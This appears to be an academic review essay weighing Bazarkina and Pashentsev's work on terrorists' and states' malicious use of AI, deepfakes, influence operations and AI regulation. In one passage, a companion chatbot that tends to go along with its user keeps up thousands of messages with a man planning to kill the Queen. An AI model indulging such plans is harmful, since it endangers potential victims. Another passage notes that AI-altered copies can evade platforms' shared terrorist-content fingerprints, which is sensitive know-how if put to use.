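Almost all of this is propaganda, and a few people can produce a lot of it. Bolpagni, in *The use of Artificial Intelligence*, found that a single user had posted ten AI-made videos on Islamic State's chat server. The Southport image came from an X account called Europe Invasion, not from a known terrorist group, and its view count doesn't show how many people believed it or acted on it. Delhi is the only case in the table in which AI may have helped someone prepare an actual attack. The evidence is an allegation in a charge sheet, which doesn't show what help ChatGPT gave beyond what YouTube provided.

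Bazarkina's general forecast was right, since extremists did take up AI once anyone could use it. She also warned that propagandists could make an invented person say anything, and Islamic State has since done this with AI-generated newsreaders.

Other forecasts have been less accurate. She expected terrorists to look for programmers and AI developers, but commercial tools have made such people less necessary. In 2024 Wells thought most terrorists lacked the skills and computing power to create a full "terrorist GPT" for recruitment. By May 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had 368,944 text-generating models that anyone could download. Byman and Subrahmanian argue in the CSIS brief that even a mediocre developer could turn one of these into an extremist chatbot. They also say terrorists could add AI guidance to drones, but cite no group that has done so.

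Bazarkina's account also leaves out some of the more routine uses of AI, which came first, such as translation. Terrorist groups used to depend on a few people for translations, which were often poor, but AI can now produce a text in many languages almost at once. Wells adds that AI may help terrorists evade the "digital fingerprints" that technology companies share so that all of them can quickly remove known terrorist images and videos. A copy altered with AI may no longer match the fingerprint.

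### Whether a chatbot can recruit

The case closest to her recruitment forecast is that of Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested the 19-year-old at Windsor Castle, where he had gone with a loaded crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot "girlfriend", according to ICCT's *The Radicalization (and Counter-radicalization) Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. The chatbot came from a commercial companion app, with no terrorist recruiter behind it, and such apps tend to go along with what the user wants. Bazarkina was right that software could provide the emotional side of recruitment, but she had imagined a terrorist group running it.

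Researchers disagree about how far such groups have got with AI. Czornik (2025), in *AI and GenAI as Tools in the Hands of Islamic Terrorist Organizations*, writes that these groups can and do use it for propaganda aimed at people of a particular age or gender. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin reviewed the research for CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, and found no evidence of terrorists targeting individuals in this way. They also think nobody has shown how to automate radicalisation, which usually depends on a person's relationships and circumstances. Their position is stronger for now, given how few cases there are.

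Baele, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the wider disagreement as two deliberately exaggerated positions. On the alarming view, AI gives extremists an endless supply of cheap content in any language, persuasive chatbots, and new ways to blackmail and harass people. In one of his examples, a YouTuber in 2022 trained a language model on three years of posts from an extremist message board and flooded the board with tens of thousands of new ones. The human users took a long time to notice. On the reassuring view, laws and safeguards will catch up, the police will use AI too, and many extremists will avoid it because a machine-written sermon has no authority.

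Baele accepts neither. He expects a repeating cycle in which extremists adopt a technology, states respond with more surveillance and criminal law, and extremists adapt again. The state would become more intrusive but no safer. He calls extremists' current use of generative AI "sporadic and disjointed".

Bazarkina is closer to the alarmed side. She lists new dangers and, apart from her remarks on the far left, seldom asks why a group might refuse a tool that would help it. Her study of *Kybernetiq* could help answer that question. Glazzard and his co-authors suggest in *CTC Sentinel* that jihadists in particular risk losing legitimacy if they rely on AI. *Kybernetiq*'s editors had apparently seen a similar problem with technology in general and were trying to solve it.

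### Effects on the audience

The CTC Sentinel article shares one important idea with Bazarkina's work, that terrorism is a form of communication. It describes how terrorists were quick to exploit newspapers, television and social media. For attacks, however, terrorists prefer cheap and reliable tools. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA timed its bombs with a Swiss device made to remind drivers when their parking ran out. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks, but researchers still can't confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

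They also doubt that more propaganda will produce many more terrorists. People ignore most of what they see and judge the rest by what they and their friends already believe. AI also lets everyone else publish more, so terrorists have to compete harder for attention.

This is a serious objection to Bazarkina's forecast about recruitment. It has less force against her older work on the aftermath of attacks, because a false story can do harm then without converting anyone. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, internet users wrongly named a student, Sunil Tripathi, as a suspect, and the claim spread to traditional media. This happened without AI, but AI makes such stories easier to produce and illustrate.

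One British case comes close to what Bazarkina feared. In November 2023, shortly before a planned peace march, two deepfakes on TikTok appeared to show London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, dismissing the importance of Remembrance Day. Wells reports that far-right groups spread them and then held a violent counter-protest. The march was already controversial, so the violence might have happened anyway.

In *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond*, Blasiak (2025) argues that a fake broadcast can leave doubts even after a platform removes it. Blasiak also reports on a June 2025 workshop with regulators, police and civil society groups, where participants thought that trust was the value most at risk.

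Bazarkina's list of audiences can help researchers ask better questions than how many people saw a post. A researcher studying the Southport image could ask which politicians responded to it, whether journalists repeated its message and whom people blamed. They might find that an image with 900,000 views changed very little, or that one with far fewer views provoked a minister into a mistake. In her account of AI in the monograph, Bazarkina does not trace any fake's effects across these audiences, so the approach remains promising but untested.

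She does describe a practical response, the EU's crisis protocol for terrorist material that spreads rapidly online. The EU drew it up after the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Under the protocol, governments, Europol and internet companies alert one another, coordinate their response and review it afterwards. Governments are also supposed to give the public facts throughout the crisis, partly to prevent disinformation. Bazarkina considers the protocol an important achievement. It could help with the forged claims of responsibility in the 2019 scenarios, though she warns that EU agencies depend on the intelligence that national governments choose to share.

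Warnings about AI can also affect the public. In CTC Sentinel, Glazzard and his co-authors fear a cycle in which people find a danger more plausible simply because they keep hearing about it. They point out that the case for invading Iraq in 2003 relied heavily on fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. In Bazarkina's own account, terrorists count on governments to overreact, so exaggerated warnings about terrorists' use of AI could help them.

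## Her studies of states, propaganda and regulation

In three joint works from 2020 to 2024, Bazarkina moved from studying terrorists to studying states as victims of malicious AI, as regulators and sometimes as culprits. She and Pashentsev wrote an article on the BRICS countries in 2020 and the chapter on Russia in the 2024 BRICS report. Later in 2024 they worked with Ekaterina Mikhalevich, a researcher at St Petersburg State University, to compare American, European and Chinese regulation.

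### Threats to China and India

In their 2020 article, Bazarkina and Pashentsev predict that BRICS countries will face more psychological attacks as AI develops. They illustrate such attacks by applying the three levels of threat to cases from China, India and Russia.

Their first-level case is a speech by the billionaire George Soros at Davos in 2019. Soros called China's president, Xi Jinping, the most dangerous opponent of open societies. He warned that AI could strengthen totalitarian control, for instance through a system that profiles citizens and decides what privileges they get. They count the speech as a threat to China's psychological security because Soros accused the state itself of using AI maliciously.

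The second-level case is a phishing campaign. In 2019 the security company Anomali found a website that imitated the login page for the Chinese Foreign Ministry's email. The site was part of a wider attempt to steal passwords, mainly from people working in state trade, defence, aviation and foreign affairs. The attackers apparently wanted China's plans, so any public alarm was a side effect. The authors say the threat could rise to the third level if the stolen information became widely known. They give no evidence that the attackers used AI.

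Bazarkina and Pashentsev also discuss two chatbots that the Chinese company Tencent withdrew in 2017. When a user wrote "Long live the Communist Party!", one replied by asking whether such a corrupt and incompetent regime could live forever. The other said its "Chinese dream" was to go to America. Bazarkina and Pashentsev worry that users with "reactionary" views could train a chatbot to spread those views, and that hostile groups could do so on purpose. They don't accuse the developers of trying to discredit China. Users can influence chatbots in this way, but the only sign of harm in this case was criticism of the government.

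In India, the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party circulated two altered videos of its Delhi leader, Manoj Tiwari, before a local election in February 2020. Tiwari had recorded a message in Hindi, and the party used AI to change his facial expressions and lip movements so that he seemed to speak Haryanvi in one video and English in the other. Party representatives said they sent the videos to about 5,800 WhatsApp groups. A party official, Neelkant Bakshi, said the party made the English version because voters had liked the Haryanvi one. But he also said somebody had altered a video of Tiwari without the party's consent, and he condemned the technology.

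The authors don't assign the Delhi videos a level, though they describe malicious deepfakes as aimed directly at public consciousness, which would make them third-level. The videos gave voters a false impression of how Tiwari had spoken, but his own party wanted to send the message. The pornographic deepfake of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, described in the same article, is a much clearer case of malice.

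### Russia as a target

Much of the Russia chapter in the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting report is about fraud. In September 2021, fraudsters used a deepfake of Oleg Tinkov, the founder of Tinkoff Bank, to advertise a fake investment offer and collect people's contact details. An AI developer quoted in the chapter said that by early 2024 criminals needed only 3 to 20 seconds of someone's speech to fake a voice message. Staff at his university had already received written messages that seemed to come from the rector, and he expected fake voice messages to follow.

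Other cases in the chapter have less to do with AI. One Telegram bot, supposedly based on ChatGPT, offered to find intimate photographs of anyone for 399 roubles, then took the money and sent nothing. The fraudsters were exploiting ChatGPT's reputation and may not have used AI at all. The chapter also cites a survey in which 45% of Russians said they had experienced phishing in 2021, slightly more than the year before. It treats this as a sign that attackers can master AI quickly, although the figure covers all kinds of phishing.

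The most serious case is from 5 June 2023, when some radio and television stations in Russian regions broadcast a fake address in which President Putin seemed to announce martial law in three regions and a mobilisation. The broadcast resembled the forged official messages that Bazarkina and Pashentsev had imagined in 2019, and they say it opened a new stage of psychological confrontation in the war in Ukraine. Their evidence is a single news report. They don't say who made the deepfake, how many people heard it or how anyone reacted, so the case shows that such an attack is possible but not how much it can achieve.

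Bazarkina and Pashentsev also classify a 2020 American advertisement as a third-level threat. RepresentUs, a campaign group, made deepfakes of Putin and Kim Jong-un telling Americans that neither Russia nor North Korea needed to interfere in the US election because Americans would destroy their democracy themselves. The group wanted people to check their voter registration and volunteer at the polls. The video ended with a disclaimer that the footage was not real. Fox News, CNN and MSNBC were due to show the advertisement but withdrew it at the last minute. Bazarkina and Pashentsev argue that it strengthened a stereotype of Putin as a dictator.

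The chapter then covers the work of American technology companies in Ukraine. Microsoft helped the Ukrainian government move its data to computing centres across Europe. Clearview AI supplied facial recognition based on 20 billion online images, which can help identify suspected spies and the dead. Primer's software transcribed and translated intercepted conversations between Russian soldiers. The authors add that General Paul Nakasone, then head of the US National Security Agency, confirmed in 2022 that the United States had carried out offensive, defensive and information operations in support of Ukraine. They infer that such operations would be impossible without the big technology companies, but Nakasone doesn't mention those companies in the interview as they quote it.

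These examples show that private AI companies can take sides in a war, but it is less clear why they belong in a study of malicious use. Russia had launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and moving government data out of reach of an attack is defensive. Facial recognition in wartime raises serious concerns about privacy and mistaken identity, which the chapter doesn't examine.

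### Google's rankings and the word "malicious"

The term is hardest to apply to deranking, which means lowering a site's place in search results by changing the algorithm. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said Google would lower the ranking of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik to fight misinformation. He denied that this was censorship and said he was "very strongly in favor of ranking". RT objected that Google had told the US Congress it had found no manipulation of its platform by RT.

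Bazarkina and Pashentsev use the case to argue that lawful organisations can misuse AI openly. They are right that a legal use of AI can still be a misuse. A dominant search company can cut an outlet's audience without a court order, and readers may never notice what is missing. Schmidt also named particular outlets, which makes the decision look more political than a general rule against false stories would.

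Every search engine must rank some sites below others, so a lower ranking can't be malicious in itself. The authors would need to show that Google demoted accurate reporting, broke its own rules or acted on a government's orders. They don't examine whether RT and Sputnik had published falsehoods, and they don't measure how far the outlets fell in the results or how many readers they lost. In 2020 they called deranking a threat of the "second level or higher", and in 2024 they moved it to the third level without new evidence about what Google had done.

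| Case | Level given | Use of AI | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soros's speech, 2019 | First | None | Not shown |
| Phishing against Chinese ministries, 2019 | Second | Not shown | Yes, a false login page |
| Google's deranking, 2017 | Second or higher, later third | Ranking algorithm | Not shown; Schmidt discussed it publicly |
| RepresentUs advertisement, 2020 | Third | Deepfake | No, the video said it was fake |
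| False Putin address, 2023 | Third | Deepfake | Yes |

Only the false address clearly involves both AI and an attempt to deceive, but all five were unwelcome to the Chinese or Russian government. Because they have no test for what is "antisocial", the authors tend to treat hostility to a state as harm to its society.

The problem is most serious with criticism. In the Russian International Affairs Council's *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security*, Pashentsev associates first-level threats with "deliberately distorted interpretations" of AI, but the authors offer no evidence that Soros knowingly distorted the facts. Their definition of malicious use also covers corrupt state institutions, and that part would have no practical effect if nobody could accuse a state of misusing AI.

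They treat Russian critics in a similar way. When parliament debated a special legal regime for AI in Moscow in 2020, the news agency RIA Katyusha compared it to a Chinese-style "concentration camp". They see this comparison as a sign that negative campaigns against AI could spread. But they partly share the critics' concern, accepting that companies might abuse personal data collected under the law. In the same article, they call for open public discussion and say that differing opinions about technology are crucial. This good advice is difficult to reconcile with classifying a speech as a security threat.

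### Russia's own use of AI for influence

The Russia chapter describes Russian AI for recognising speech, finding weapons caches in drone images and spotting wanted people in crowds. Neither the chapter nor the 2020 article examines whether the Russian state uses AI to influence people abroad. Both mention American accusations that Russia interfered in the 2016 US election, but only to explain why technology companies acted against RT and Sputnik.

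In July 2024, three months after the report came out, the US Justice Department announced action against 968 X accounts that it said belonged to a Russian "bot farm" enhanced with AI. It alleged that a deputy editor-in-chief of RT had organised the software's development. In May 2025, the French government agency VIGINUM published an analysis of 77 operations by a Russian network called Storm-1516, whose methods included videos faked with AI. The next month, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably run from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write German-language posts about Germany's federal election that year.

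These reports come from governments in conflict with Russia and from an American company, so they warrant the same caution as a report from a Russian ministry's academy. But they are more specific than most of the Russia chapter, because they identify accounts, websites and methods that other researchers can check. They don't show that the operations changed many people's minds.

The operations may have relied less on deepfakes than Bazarkina and Pashentsev would expect. *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, describes how disinformation groups in general use language models to write articles and comments and to coordinate networks of false accounts. Deepfakes had limited practical importance because realistic recordings were expensive to make and harder to spread than text. The cost has since fallen, so this may be changing.

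Bazarkina and Pashentsev's best argument is that lawful and powerful organisations can misuse AI openly, but they weaken it by leaving out Russia's operations. If they are right, a study of Russia should examine whether Russian organisations do this. The chapter covers an American campaign group's advertisement but not RT's alleged bots.

### American, European and Chinese rules

Bazarkina, Pashentsev and Mikhalevich published their comparison of regulation in late 2024 in the Russian journal *Contemporary Europe*. They ask how the three jurisdictions deal with malicious use of AI rather than with AI in general.

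They found a "boom" in American rule-making but no federal system for countering malicious use of AI. By 1 June 2024, members of Congress had introduced 92 bills on AI. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to notify the government and share their safety tests. A draft rule would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that could be used for malicious activity. The authors object that this wording is ambiguous and could deprive foreigners of American computing power. The objection is fair, but their own use of "malicious" is equally ambiguous.

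They conclude that EU lawmakers concentrated on developers and lawful users of AI, while police bodies such as Europol paid most attention to criminals. One of Europol's cases was from Spain, where minors photographed at least 22 young women and used an AI app to turn the pictures into sexual images. The authors support their conclusion by noting that the word "malicious" occurs only twice in the AI Act. But they cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal, not the law adopted in 2024, and what they call Articles 50 and 51 are introductory recitals in that proposal.

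Counting the word is a poor method anyway, because a law can forbid malicious conduct without using the word. Article 50 of the adopted Act requires people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose that they did so, with some exceptions. The Act also bans AI that deliberately manipulates or deceives people in ways likely to cause significant harm. The authors are right about the law's main emphasis but understate what it does about psychological manipulation.

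They consider China's approach the most centralised. Rules in force since March 2022 require companies that recommend online content to keep databases for identifying "illegal and harmful" information, and set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for malicious use of their algorithms. Another set, in force since January 2023, forbids using AI to produce or spread false news. The authors also say China's "socially oriented development" leaves antisocial groups fewer opportunities, but they give no figures, such as on fraud or deepfakes, to support this.

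Under the Chinese rules, as with Google's rankings, somebody has to decide what is harmful or false. The authors present a state's power to decide this as protection against malicious use, but they treat a company's decision to demote state media as an example of malicious use. There may be good reasons to trust a government more than a company, but the authors would need to explain them, especially where citizens can't easily challenge the government's decision. They do recognise that China hasn't solved the problem of technology monopolies, and they recommend that Russia study all three approaches critically.

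Regulation in the US, the EU and China has changed since. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and in May signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The act covers only one malicious use. Under a later US proposal, Congress would ensure that federal agencies can counter AI-enabled fraud, according to conference slides by Pavel Kuznetsov, a Russian information-security expert. In the EU, the ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025 and has amended its Cybersecurity Law to promote AI and its use in network security. Kuznetsov's slides describe the amendment, with a question mark, as a rather soft approach.

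### Proposals for BRICS

Bazarkina and Pashentsev think international rules need a firm basis in national ones, but they don't want BRICS countries to wait. In 2020 they proposed a BRICS working group of technical specialists and social scientists to coordinate research and practical work against malicious use. It would study military and political uses of AI, interference in members' internal affairs and "unlawful" sanctions. Combining these skills makes sense for the same reasons as it did in the research centres they suggested in 2019. But sanctions have little to do with AI, and including them could easily turn a technical body into a diplomatic one.

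They also proposed a communication network that would automatically translate messages into the recipient's language. They recognised that it would need protection, since an attacker could provoke a conflict as easily by corrupting the translation of an official document as by making a deepfake. In 2020 they thought the network was not yet feasible. Good machine translation is now widely available, so the main difficulty would be getting the governments to trust a shared system with their messages.

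Their other proposals are public education about AI and, in the Russia chapter, shared standards on personal data. States would agree on when using such data for AI counts as a breach and how to protect the data, if necessary by restricting certain kinds of AI. This could help against fraud and targeted manipulation, which often depend on knowing a lot about the victim. The members would still have to agree on how much data their own security services may collect, which the authors don't discuss.

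BRICS has since adopted some similar ideas. In 2023 Xi Jinping announced that the members had agreed to set up an AI study group. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance that warns of "malicious uses of AI technologies". It says realistic fake content may manipulate public opinion, incite unrest and undermine trust in institutions, and it calls for media education, tools to flag disinformation and protection of personal data. Many governments and researchers had made similar proposals, so the resemblance doesn't show that Bazarkina and Pashentsev influenced the text.

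Ministers reaffirmed their support for the statement in 2026, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. That September, the leaders emphasised AI's "immense opportunities" for economic growth, according to Zhang's (2026) *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*.

Some former Soviet states have gone further towards common rules. In April 2025 the parliamentary assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States adopted a model law on AI that encourages shared terminology, according to *Legislative Regulation of Measures to Counter the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism (UNOCT). The assembly was also finishing a model law against terrorists' use of autonomous and robotic systems. National parliaments can adapt such texts but don't have to adopt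 them.

The Rio statement lets each country make its own rules and does not create the working group or the translation network. It covers only non-military AI, so it excludes the military uses that Bazarkina and Pashentsev had suggested as one subject for the working group.
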